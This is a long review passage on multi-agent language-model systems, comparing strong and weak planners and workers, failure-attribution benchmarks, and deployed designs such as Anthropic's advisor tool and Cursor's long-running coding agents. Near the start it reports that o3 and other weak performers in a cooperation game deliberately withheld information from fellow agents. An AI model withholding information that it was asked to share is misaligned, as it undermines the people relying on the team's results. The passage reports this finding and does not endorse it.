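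A simple program completes about 204 tasks by requesting every missing piece, answering every request and immediately submitting each finished task. The researchers expressed each model's result as a percentage of that number. They also ran two variants to find out where models went wrong. In one, software made all the requests and the agents only had to answer them. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to ask and submit.

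| Model | Normal game (%) | Software makes requests (%) | Software answers requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

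Yadav and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.16 between score and general capability across all eight models. They measured capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 per cent of the optimum in the normal game, while the less capable o3-mini reached 50 per cent.

Eight models are too few to establish that capability and cooperation are unrelated. The 95 per cent interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, and a correlation among eight models must exceed 0.7 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The contrast between o3 and o3-mini shows that a more capable model doesn't always cooperate better, but not how often that happens.

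o3 scored 95 per cent when software answered its requests, so it could evidently work out what it needed and submit its tasks. It scored 15 per cent when it only had to answer requests, and Yadav and colleagues conclude that it withheld information. They also read the reasoning that agents wrote before acting, and found that when poorly performing models failed, they had often explicitly decided to withhold information.

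The two variants don't explain why o3 did so much worse than o3-mini in the normal game, because the models scored similarly in both variants. The variants may also have changed the behaviour they were meant to measure. In the normal game, o3-mini answered 95 per cent of requests, yet its score fell by two-thirds when software made the requests automatically. It may have handled the number or form of these requests poorly.

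Asking for information and deciding what to do with it is more like a planner's job than answering requests is. When every request was guaranteed an answer, six of the eight models scored between 75 and 95 per cent, and the other two scored 26 and 14. That gap resembles the capability threshold for planners in *PEAR*, although the two low scorers, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, may have failed for different reasons. Failing to answer is more like a worker's failure, and a strong planner would be of limited use if its workers withheld what they found.

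Simple remedies helped with both kinds of failure. Step-by-step instructions to ask, answer and submit roughly doubled the results of models that had trouble playing the game. A small bonus for each truthful answer helped models that withheld information. A planner could supply such instructions, but this is untested because every game used ten copies of a single model and had no planner.

### Models that direct copies of themselves

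*GVS5H* (Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains when a model that already solves most of its tasks directs copies of itself. The tests used 100 recent, difficult programming problems, and the models had no training for the planner's role. If teams stop being worthwhile once a model can solve 45 per cent of its tasks alone, there should have been no gains.

The system keeps a shared record, called a ledger, in files. The planner reads the problem and writes a short strategy with three to six tasks. One worker then lists possible approaches and pitfalls without writing any code. The planner then assigns one task at a time, and a fresh copy of the model carries it out and updates the notes and the program. For the 73 problems with suitable public examples, software runs the program on those examples and reports the first failure to the planner. The loop continues for up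 to ten rounds.

In the main test, five models attempted the problems both ways, five times each. The last column, computed from the scores, gives the share of each model's original failures that the arrangement eliminated.

| Model | One call (%) | Directing copies of itself (%) | Gain (points) | Failures eliminated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.4 | 92.0 | 3.6 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 84.2 | 93.0 | 8.8 | 56 |
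| GPT-5.6-Terra | 80.8 | 88.0 | 7.2 | 38 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 70.4 | 81.2 | 10.8 | 36 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66.8 | 92.4 | 25.6 | 77 |

All five models scored far above 45 per cent with a single call, and all five did better in the planned version. This doesn't directly refute the threshold, because Gao's comparison favours the team more than Kim's does. Kim's single agents could use tools and react to the results over several steps, whereas Gao's baseline is one answer, given without running the examples. The planned version also used about three times as many output tokens on average, and the researchers didn't test a model working alone with that many. The gains therefore combine the effects of planning, extra attempts and a reliable check on most problems.

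Gao and colleagues conclude that smaller models tend to gain more. The weaker models gained the most percentage points, but they had more room to improve. As a share of each model's original failures, the gains were similar for DeepSeek and the two GPT models, while the two Qwen models stood out.

The Qwen models were also the most likely to reach the limit of 128,000 tokens per call. Qwen3.8-27B did so in 150 of its 500 single calls, compared with 11 for DeepSeek and none for the GPT models. When the researchers almost doubled the limit, its score rose only to 70.0 per cent, and in eight calls it got stuck and used the whole allowance without producing any code. In one, it repeated the same phrase 7,743 times. Splitting the work into short calls and saving the results protected it from such failures.

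Unfinished answers directly account for only 5.6 of the 25.6 points. Qwen3.8-27B produced no code in 35 of the 500 single calls, and the planned version solved 28 of those cases. Gao and colleagues examined transcripts of problems that only the planned version solved. They attribute much of the improvement to splitting up the problem and recording each argument before writing code, so that the next call could build on that argument.

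Qwen3.8-27B scored lowest of the five models with a single call but second highest when it directed copies of itself, so ranking the models by solo score would have placed it last as a planner. But not every model improved on its single-call score. The researchers tested eleven model configurations in all, some on an earlier version of the system, and report that some models stayed level and others got worse.

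## What records of failed runs attribute to planning

Gao and colleagues read transcripts to find out why planning had helped their models. Other researchers look for the causes of failure in the logs of failed runs, which record what each agent received, wrote and did. Some sort the failures into types, and others identify the agent and step responsible. If these judgements were reliable, researchers could use one system's failures to decide whether to replace its planner or its workers, with less work than a crossed experiment requires.

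### Types of failure

The best-known classification of failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Six expert annotators studied seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. They reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Because the researchers had refined the categories through repeated tests of agreement, this figure shows that trained people can apply the definitions consistently, not that the definitions identify causes.

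The published shares of failures differ between versions of the work. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes an early set, in which 41.8 per cent were specification issues, 36.9 per cent were misalignment between agents, and 21.3 per cent concerned verification.

The first figure can include workers' failures as well as the planner's. Planners write specifications, but this group also covers disobeying a specification, repeating steps and losing the conversation history, all of which a worker can also do. The second group includes failing to ask for clarification. In the retailer example, that label would fit a worker that never asked what "debt" covers, even though the planner should have specified it. Verification failures are the planner's only in systems where the planner checks the work.

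MAST may also miss some of the planner's own mistakes. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST comes from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. For agents that keep their information private, the paper adds a group of failures in discovering and delegating to other agents. Two of them, both routing errors, have no counterpart in MAST: never finding out that another agent has a needed capability, and letting the wording of a description decide which agent gets found.

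### Naming the agent and the step

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to attribute each failure to one agent and one step. Their dataset, Who&When, has 184 failure logs from 127 systems. Three annotators labelled each log with its decisive error, meaning one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If there were several, they chose the earliest.

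Annotators can't see how a corrected run would have gone, so they have to imagine it. They were uncertain about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels, and they had to blame one agent even when none had made an obvious mistake.

Zhang and colleagues then had language models make the same judgements. The best average accuracy was 53.5 per cent for naming the agent and 14.2 per cent for naming the step, though these figures come from two different methods. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that naming the agent is easier because an agent may act many times in one run. A method can therefore pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

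Some of the logs came from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs several workers. In those logs, the annotators most often blamed WebSurfer, the worker that browses the web, not the orchestrator. This seems to support the hypothesis that the worker limits the system, and it agrees with *Multi²*, which found that faulty sub-goals caused only 2 of 54 failures.

But a count of which model erred first doesn't show which errors a better planner would have caught. In the earlier example of checking with one retry, a worker succeeds on 60 per cent of tasks, and a planner that checks its results raises that to about 74 per cent. Without the check, every failure starts with a worker's error and would be logged as the worker's, even though a planner that checked would have prevented 36 per cent of them. A worker that takes many steps also has more chances to err than a planner that takes few,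 even if the worker is more reliable at each step.

### A failure with two explanations

It can be hard to separate the planner's role in a failure from the worker's. In tests by Luo and colleagues, for example, an attempt to map population density in Pennsylvania failed even though the plan correctly specified density. The worker called the wrong function, and revising the plan didn't help.

The worker made the first visible error, but the planner could have named the right function or had the worker inspect the data first, as happened in the version of the system that wrote code. The planner also had a chance to correct the error after receiving the bad result.

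Whether the planner or the worker made the decisive error depends on what the worker would have done after inspecting the data. If it would still have chosen the wrong function, the decisive error was the worker's. If it would have chosen the right one, the planner made the earliest decisive error. If correcting either the plan or the function call would have been enough, the failure is attributed to the planner only because planning comes first. Luo and colleagues label such failures as calls to the wrong function, which describes what happened but not whether the planner or the worker should have prevented it.

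*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that some failures have no single correct explanation. A task can have several workable routes, so reasonable experts can blame different steps, and different agents, for the same failure. It therefore asks models to identify a set of plausible explanations. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also does not require a single answer when a failure has several causes, and scores how well a method ranks the candidates.

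### How the rule shifts the blame

Even with the same planner and workers, the share of failures attributed to planning depends on whether the earliest or the last error in a run is blamed. In the baseline chain from the probability models, one plan in ten is bad and all five steps go right about 60 per cent of the time, so 46 per cent of runs fail. Bad plans account for 22 per cent of these failures if the earliest error is blamed, but 13 per cent if the last one is. These figures assume that steps go wrong as often under a bad plan as under a good one.

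The 9-point difference comes from runs in which the plan was bad and a later step also went wrong. Correcting the plan would not have saved those runs unless it also prevented the later error. The best argument for the rule is that errors do affect later steps. When a worker fails because its instruction was impossible, the failure should not be attributed to the worker.

The rule also affects which automated methods score well. *StepFinder* (2026) reports that its method beats those based on language models on Who&When while using far fewer resources. The method scores each step for signs of trouble and is designed to give more attention to early steps. That may help it find real causes, but any method that favours early steps should score better when the labels also favour them.

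### Higher accuracy in 2026

Newer methods find the labelled step much more often. *DeFA* (2026) connects each step to the earlier ones it relied on and the later ones it affected. With GLM-5.2, it found the exact step in 52.7 per cent of one set of failures, and it beat the best rival method by 7.6 to 9.8 points with each of three models. *ReCast* (2026) trains a system to represent root causes differently from other steps. Its tests include TraceElephant, a benchmark from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) that has fuller records of each run.

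| Benchmark | Method | Exact step found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best prompting method in the original study | 14.2 |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One runs | *ReCast* | 27.0 |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent runs | *ReCast* | 35.7 |
| AFTraj-2K | GPT-5.6 Luna, judging step by step | 54.4 |
| AFTraj-2K | *ReCast* | 84.1 |
| Who&When Pro, text tasks | Three models, judging step by step | 66–72 |

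The benchmarks differ so much that the table doesn't measure progress. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes how Who&When Pro, in the last row, creates failures by replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error. This removes annotators' doubts about where the error is, but an inserted error may stand out more than one that a system makes by itself. The benchmark also can't measure how often real planners err, because the researchers decide where the errors go.

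On Who&When Pro, the three models that found the faulty step in about two-thirds of cases named the right kind of error in only 24 to 28 per cent. *DeFA* raised that to between 34 and 41 per cent. A developer who wants to know whether planning is at fault needs to know the kind of error as well as the step, because a planner's step can fail through a bad plan, a misread result or a badly formatted command.

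### Testing the blame by running again

*DoVer* (2025) treats an explanation drawn from a log as a hypothesis to test. It divides a run at the points where the planner revised its plan, proposes an error in each part, edits the suspected message or plan, and reruns the system from there. In the Pennsylvania case, one replay could add the inspection of the data and another could name the right function. If only the second succeeded, the evidence that the worker was at fault would be much stronger.

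A replay needs a control, because language models don't behave identically each time. Suppose the Pennsylvania run would succeed in three of ten repeats with nothing changed. One success after an edit would then be weak evidence that the edit helped. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* cites methods that also replay the original action, as a placebo. The replay must also restore the state of the files, websites and databases, or the run may change for reasons unrelated to the edit.

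Even a well-controlled replay usually shows only that a different instruction would have worked. Choosing a planner also requires knowing whether a more capable model would have written that instruction. To test that, researchers would have to hand the run to another planner at the same point and complete it many times. Liu and colleagues did something close to this when they trained *E³-Orch*, but the alternative plans they compared all came from the same planner.

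### Bad plans and good plans badly carried out

A failed run can also result from a sound plan that nobody followed. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* tried to separate the two cases with three open models, each of which planned and carried out its own tasks. In the generic set-up, the model wrote a plan and then worked through the task one action at a time, with the plan in view but nothing to enforce it. In the others, software made the model work in one of four ways:

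- follow a predefined plan to the end
- take one step at a time and revise the rest (sequential)
- split the task into sub-goals and give them to workers (hierarchical)
- carry out several plans and let a judge pick the best result (search)

These are the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 134 simulated household tasks. Another language model rated the plans from 0 to 3.

| Set-up | Plan quality | Whole plan completed (%) | Tasks solved (%) |
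|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | – | – | 44.0 |
| Generic, plan not enforced | 2.84 | – | 48.0 |
| Predefined | 2.75 | 58.7 | 55.6 |
| Sequential | 2.84 | 100.0 | 63.3 |
| Hierarchical | 2.72 | 37.1 | 84.0 |
| Search | 2.53 | 98.5 | 91.8 |

Plans in the generic and sequential set-ups got the same rating, but the sequential set-up's solve rate was 15 points higher. This suggests that the generic set-up's main weakness was execution, although the sequential set-up also revised its plan after each step, which is itself planning and probably accounts for part of the gain. Search had several attempts at each task, so its lead is partly due to retries. In a fairer comparison, the generic loop without a plan also got three attempts and the same judge, and search's solve rate on these tasks was still 12 to 38 points higher, depending on the model.

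The middle column shows why a log can mislead. The sequential version completed every plan but failed on over a third of the tasks, so either the plans were worse than they looked or completing a step didn't mean achieving its purpose. The hierarchical version finished its plan on only 37 per cent of tasks but solved 84 per cent, so it solved at least 47 per cent with part of the plan undone. Its plans averaged 13 steps, compared with 4 in the sequential version, and many of those steps were perhaps unnecessary. Someone who read only its failed runs would see unfinished plans and might well blame them for the failures.

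Ratings of the plans were almost useless for predicting success, as individual ratings correlated with results at 0.18 at most. Plan quality could still matter, because most of these plans scored close to the maximum, which left little variation to compare with results, and the judge was a fairly small model.

Judging whether a run followed its plan is difficult too. Two people who checked 100 of the study's runs agreed with each other only modestly (a kappa of 0.35), and the software that produced the study's percentages agreed with them about as well. The headline finding that 22 to 45 per cent of generic runs followed their plans omits the study's lowest result, 12 per cent for Gemma 4 on software repairs. It also omits WebArena, a set of web tasks, where the figures in the study's table are 42 to 68 per cent. Models followed longer plans less often, keeping to 37 to 50 per cent of household-task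 plans with four or five steps and 5 to 21 per cent of those with six or seven. A single skipped step counts as a departure, so longer plans would do worse on this test even if models were equally careful at every step.

Since one model filled both roles, the study can't show whether a better planner or a better worker would have helped more. The surrounding software also affected results with the model unchanged. DeepSeek's score on software repairs, for example, rose from 36 per cent in the generic set-up to 44 per cent in the hierarchical one.

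The models were poor at choosing among the four ways of working. DeepSeek solved 72 per cent of the household tasks when it made the choice itself, and 79 per cent when the prompt included examples of tasks with suitable ways of working. It would have scored higher than either by always using the hierarchical version. Across all models and benchmarks, the choices suited individual tasks no better than the same choices shuffled at random. A reader of the log could easily miss a poor choice, because the model makes it before the first step and every later step may look reasonable.

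## Reports from deployed systems

Developers whose logs don't show whether to upgrade the planner or the workers can look at what other developers chose. Several companies have published accounts of where they used their strongest model, and most used it as the planner. Some accounts cover far longer tasks than the benchmarks, including weeks of work on one codebase. But few compare different placements of the strongest model, so most don't show whether the choice mattered.

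### A research system with a strong planner

Anthropic's Research feature answers open-ended questions by searching the web and the user's connected documents. A lead agent plans the research, starts three to five workers in parallel, reads their findings and decides whether to start more (Anthropic, *How we built our multi-agent research system*, 2025).

A system with Claude Opus 4 as the planner and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers did 90.2 per cent better than Opus 4 alone on an internal test. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The system split the task among the workers and found the answers, while Opus 4 alone searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

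The workers ran on Sonnet 4, a weaker model than Opus, so better workers can't explain this gain. Anthropic gives only the relative improvement. If the test's maximum score is 100, Opus alone can have scored at most 53. Anthropic also reports no result for a team with Sonnet as the planner, so the figure doesn't show that the planner needed to be Opus. The system card for Opus 4.5 makes that comparison with later models, and the team with the stronger planner scored much higher.

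Anthropic attributes most of the benefit to the number of tokens a team can use. In its analysis of BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. The number of tool calls and the choice of model brought the total to 95 per cent. A factor's share of the variation depends on how much that factor varied in the test, so these figures don't show that the planner's capability matters little. If token use ranged widely and the models were similar, tokens would explain most of the variation even if a much weaker model would have failed. Anthropic also found that upgrading from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

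The extra tokens are expensive. Anthropic's single agents typically use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its teams of agents use about fifteen times as many. A team therefore uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, although the cheaper worker model processes many of them.

Even with a strong planner, Anthropic had to write rules for delegation. Early versions of its system started as many as 50 workers for simple questions. When the planner gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one worker studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's research on 2025 supply chains. The planner's prompt now tells it to give each worker an objective, an output format, suggested tools and sources, and clear boundaries. The prompt also specifies one agent for a simple fact, two to four workers for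 a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. People thus made some decisions that a more capable planner might have made itself.

### Hundreds of agents on one codebase

Anthropic wrote in June 2025 that most coding tasks were poorly suited to teams of agents, because they offer less work that agents can do in parallel. But Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, ran hundreds of agents on single software projects for up to several weeks.

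Cursor first ran its agents without planners. Agents of equal rank chose their own tasks from a shared file and locked it while they updated it. They held the locks too long or failed to release them, so twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three. A version without locks was more robust, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

Cursor then separated the roles. Planners explore the code and create tasks, and can start other planners for particular areas. Each worker completes one task without coordinating with the others. After each cycle, a judge decides whether to continue. Willison (2026) compares this to subagents in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in a commentary also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Cursor also tried an integrator that checked the work and resolved conflicts, but removed it because it slowed the system and the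 workers could already resolve conflicts themselves.

Lin reports three results:

- Agents wrote a web browser from scratch in about a week, with over a million lines of code.
- They moved Cursor's own code from one web framework to another in just over three weeks. The result passed early automated checks but still needed careful human review.
- One long-running agent made video rendering 25 times faster, and Cursor accepted that code for its product.

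The line count shows that the browser project kept going, but it doesn't measure how well the browser works. There is also little to compare the project with. According to Plushcap's *Towards self-driving codebases*, a third-party summary of a later Cursor post, a single agent had failed at the browser task. That failure supports dividing the work but doesn't show how strong the planner must be.

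Lin reports that GPT-5.2 was a better planner than GPT-5.1-Codex, although OpenAI had trained the Codex model specifically for coding. This could mean that planning a software project depends more on general capability than on coding skill, or it could be because GPT-5.2 is the newer model. Lin gives no scores for the comparison. He considers prompts more important than models, also without figures.

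Cursor used trillions of tokens and doesn't give the cost. Even at 10 cents per million tokens, each trillion would cost $100,000.

### One model designs the change and another edits the files

*Separating code reasoning and editing* (2024) reports scores for both pairs of models and single models in aider, a programming assistant that works with many companies' models. In each pair, an "architect" describes how to solve a programming problem and an "editor" turns the description into changes to the files. Aider's developers wanted to use OpenAI's o1 models, which reasoned well but often got the required format for edits wrong.

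These are the percentages of problems solved when the models used the same edit format:

| Architect | Alone | With DeepSeek as editor | With GPT-4o as editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 79.7 | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.4 | 78.9 | not reported |
| GPT-4o | 71.4 | 74.4 | 75.2 |
| o1-mini | 61.1 | 69.2 | 70.7 |

In the last column, only the planner changes, and across the three planners the score rises with the score each planner gets working alone. One of them, o1-mini, is weaker than GPT-4o, the worker it directs. When o1-mini designed the changes and GPT-4o made them, the pair solved 70.7 per cent of the problems, slightly less than GPT-4o solved alone. GPT-4o did better with its own designs than with o1-mini's.

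The choice of editor mattered less. With o1-preview as the architect, scores for the three editors tested in this format ranged from 80.5 to 82.7. This is unsurprising, because the architect solves the problem and the editor mainly writes out the solution. The differences between neighbouring scores are also small. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 1/133, which suggests that the test had 133 problems, each worth about 0.75 points.

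Some of the benefit came from splitting the work into two steps, even when one model did both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each gained between 3 and 5 points when they edited from their own designs. The format of the edits also affected scores. With o1-preview as the architect, DeepSeek scored 85.0 per cent when it rewrote whole files, but this was too slow for interactive use.

Four months later, the best arrangement had changed. On a different benchmark, aider (2025) reported these results:

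| Arrangement | Problems solved (%) | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 as architect, Claude 3.5 Sonnet as editor | 64.0 | $13.29 |
| o1 alone | 61.7 | $186.50 |
| R1 alone | 56.9 | $5.42 |
| Sonnet alone | 51.6 | $14.41 |

R1 and Sonnet together scored higher than either model alone, and cost slightly less than Sonnet alone. R1 got the edit format wrong in about 3 per cent of cases, so fixing the format can directly account for less than half of the pair's 7-point gain over R1. But o1 paired with Sonnet did no better than o1 alone, and no other editor seemed to help either o1 or R1. Earlier reasoning models had gained from several different editors. An editor that compensates for a planner's weakness becomes less useful when a newer planner doesn't have that weakness.

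Runs seemed to do worse when the editor, Sonnet, received both R1's private reasoning and its final answer than when Sonnet received only the answer.

### A weaker model that asks for advice

In 2026, Anthropic began to sell an arrangement that reverses the usual order by putting the cheaper model in charge. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes how this model, called the executor, runs the whole task, calling the tools, reading the results and writing the answer. When it reaches a decision it can't make well, it asks a stronger model for advice. The advisor returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop, but can't use tools or address the user.

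Planning is therefore split between the two models. The stronger model, the advisor, may supply most of the plan, but only if the weaker executor calls it. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which a strong planner decides when weaker models work. The trained 8B planner in *ToolOrchestra* could also choose when to call GPT-5, but it could delegate work to GPT-5 as well as request guidance.

According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Advisor tool*, the executor's request for advice is empty, and the server automatically sends the advisor the whole conversation, including every tool result. The executor therefore doesn't have to write a good question. In the retailer example, if a weak executor asked for advice before extracting any figures, it wouldn't have to realise that leases were a problem. The advisor would see the user's full request and could tell the executor to settle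 the definition of debt.

The clearest result comes from BrowseComp, where Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 19.7 per cent of the questions alone and 41.2 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6 as its advisor. The improvement is far too large to be due to chance. But the advised Haiku scored 29 per cent below Sonnet 4.6 working alone, so good advice didn't make up for the weaker executor. The advised Haiku cost 85 per cent less per task than Sonnet, or about a fifth as much per correct answer.

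Haiku did much better in Anthropic's earlier search tests, where it worked under an Opus planner and the combined system comfortably beat Opus alone. The comparison is loose because the benchmarks, Opus versions and token budgets differ, but it suggests that a small model may benefit more when a strong model assigns its tasks than when it has to manage the search and ask for help.

With Sonnet 4.6 as the executor, an Opus advisor raised the score on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software repairs in nine programming languages, by 2.7 points and lowered the cost per task by 11.9 per cent. But Anthropic also switched off the advised Sonnet's step-by-step reasoning, which Sonnet alone could use before acting, and gave it a prompt written for coding with an advisor. Some of the saving may come from switching off the reasoning, and some of the gain from the prompt. The Haiku test changed neither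 the reasoning setting nor the prompt.

### Knowing when to ask

The arrangement fails if the weaker model doesn't detect that it needs help. In internal tests, Anthropic found that Haiku 4.5 requested help too rarely on coding tasks. Adding a prompt to do so before its second turn, if it hadn't already, raised its success rate by about 7 points. The same prompt made no measurable difference to Sonnet's results and slightly lowered Opus's.

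Asking the advisor too early can also do harm. On tasks where the executor would normally first ask at the seventh turn or later, a reminder before the second turn was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points. The advisor has little to read that early, and the early request can replace a later, more useful one.

No single rule suited every task. A prompt that required Haiku to ask before changing any file raised its coding results by about 7.5 points, but a similar prompt lowered its accuracy on a browsing test by about 4 points. Like the planner that sends most tasks to a default worker, the executor has to recognise the exceptions, though it doesn't need to be able to produce the answer itself. People who know what kind of task is coming can supply part of that judgement in the prompt.

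Anthropic also reports that the benefit shrinks as the executor's capability approaches the advisor's. Its software rejects any advisor that ranks below the executor. *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool*, Anthropic's guide for Claude Code users, states that Haiku 4.5 can be an executor but not an advisor. Anthropic suggests pairing two copies of Opus when an independent check matters more than cost.

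An advisor model can cost more to read the conversation than to write its advice. *Cost Optimization on the Claude API* (Lehrburger, 2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at $5 per million tokens of input and $25 per million of output. A typical piece of advice, including the advisor's reasoning, takes about 1,600 tokens and so costs about 4 cents. Reading a conversation of 50,000 tokens adds 25 cents. In Claude Code, every request incurs the full reading cost again. Developers who build their own systems can store the text already read for reuse, which Anthropic recommends for conversations with about three or more requests.

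The two models in this arrangement can come from different companies. LiteLLM, software that connects developers to many companies' models, offers the arrangement with GPT-5.6 Luna as the executor and Claude Opus 5 as the advisor. This would let outsiders test whether Anthropic's results depend on pairing two Claude models.

### Advice on where to use the strongest model

Claude Code has a setting called opusplan, in which Opus plans and Sonnet carries out the plan. Anthropic recommends an advisor for long tasks where most steps are routine but the result depends on the plan. For short tasks, or work where every step needs the strongest model, it recommends using that model throughout.

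Lehrburger, who works at Anthropic, advises developers to start with a strong model throughout the system and try cheaper ones only after making other savings. In his example, a system that decides car insurance claims, Opus 5 decided all ten test claims correctly at about 29 cents each, which gives a standard for judging any cheaper version. He measures cost per task because an expensive model can cost less overall if it finishes in fewer steps.

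In *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, Martin (2026) recommends testing a stronger model at a lower "effort" setting as another way to save money besides splitting the roles. This setting controls how much the model deliberates and checks. On a coding benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 at low effort matched the older Fable 5 at high effort for a third of the cost. Part of the saving came from lower prices, but at the old prices it would still have cost about 40 per cent less.

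Better instructions can also replace a stronger model. On a customer-support test, Sonnet 5 at low effort handled 88.9 per cent of the development tickets correctly. After Claude read the failures and added rules to the prompt, Sonnet handled 98.9 per cent, matching Opus 5 at low effort for less than half the cost. On 14 tickets not used in the tuning, Sonnet scored 90.5 per cent at about a fifth of the cost of the original set-up with Opus 4.8, which scored 78.6 per cent. With so few tickets, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

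Martin also identifies a cost of mixing models that does not show up in a comparison of their prices. Workers can reuse the planner's stored text at a large discount, but only if they use the same model and settings and their prompts begin identically. A worker running a cheaper model has to process that text again at its own full input price. When workers read the same long document, this can cancel part of the saving.

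### How quickly the advice dates

Builders' advice depends on the weaknesses of the models they were using. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns that the software around a model contains assumptions about what the model can't do, which become outdated as models improve. For example, the benefit of pairing o1 with an editor disappeared.

Instructions to check the work can also become outdated when the planning model improves. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports Anthropic's claims that Claude Opus 5 is better at delegating to subagents without being told to and better at checking its own work. Older instructions to verify make it check too much, so developers should remove them. In a test of six prompts with outdated instructions or settings, Martin found that cleaning them up for Opus 5.5 cut costs by about 9 per cent and raised accuracy by about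 2 points. Developers who replace the planner but keep the old prompt face the same problem.

The claim about delegation includes no numbers. A model may delegate more readily or write better instructions without improving the final result.

Most of these accounts come from companies that sell the models or the tools. Anthropic's tests of when to ask are internal, and Cursor's account also promotes its coding product. Aider's developers had less reason to favour one company's models, and they published the pairings that did not improve results.

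The published failures are mostly early mistakes that the builders later corrected, such as Cursor's locks or Anthropic's 50 workers. Companies have less reason to describe a team of models they replaced with a single one, or a weak planner they tried and dropped. Strong planners may therefore be common in these reports because builders tried weak ones and didn't publish the results, or only because builders assumed, mostly without testing it, that strong planners work better.
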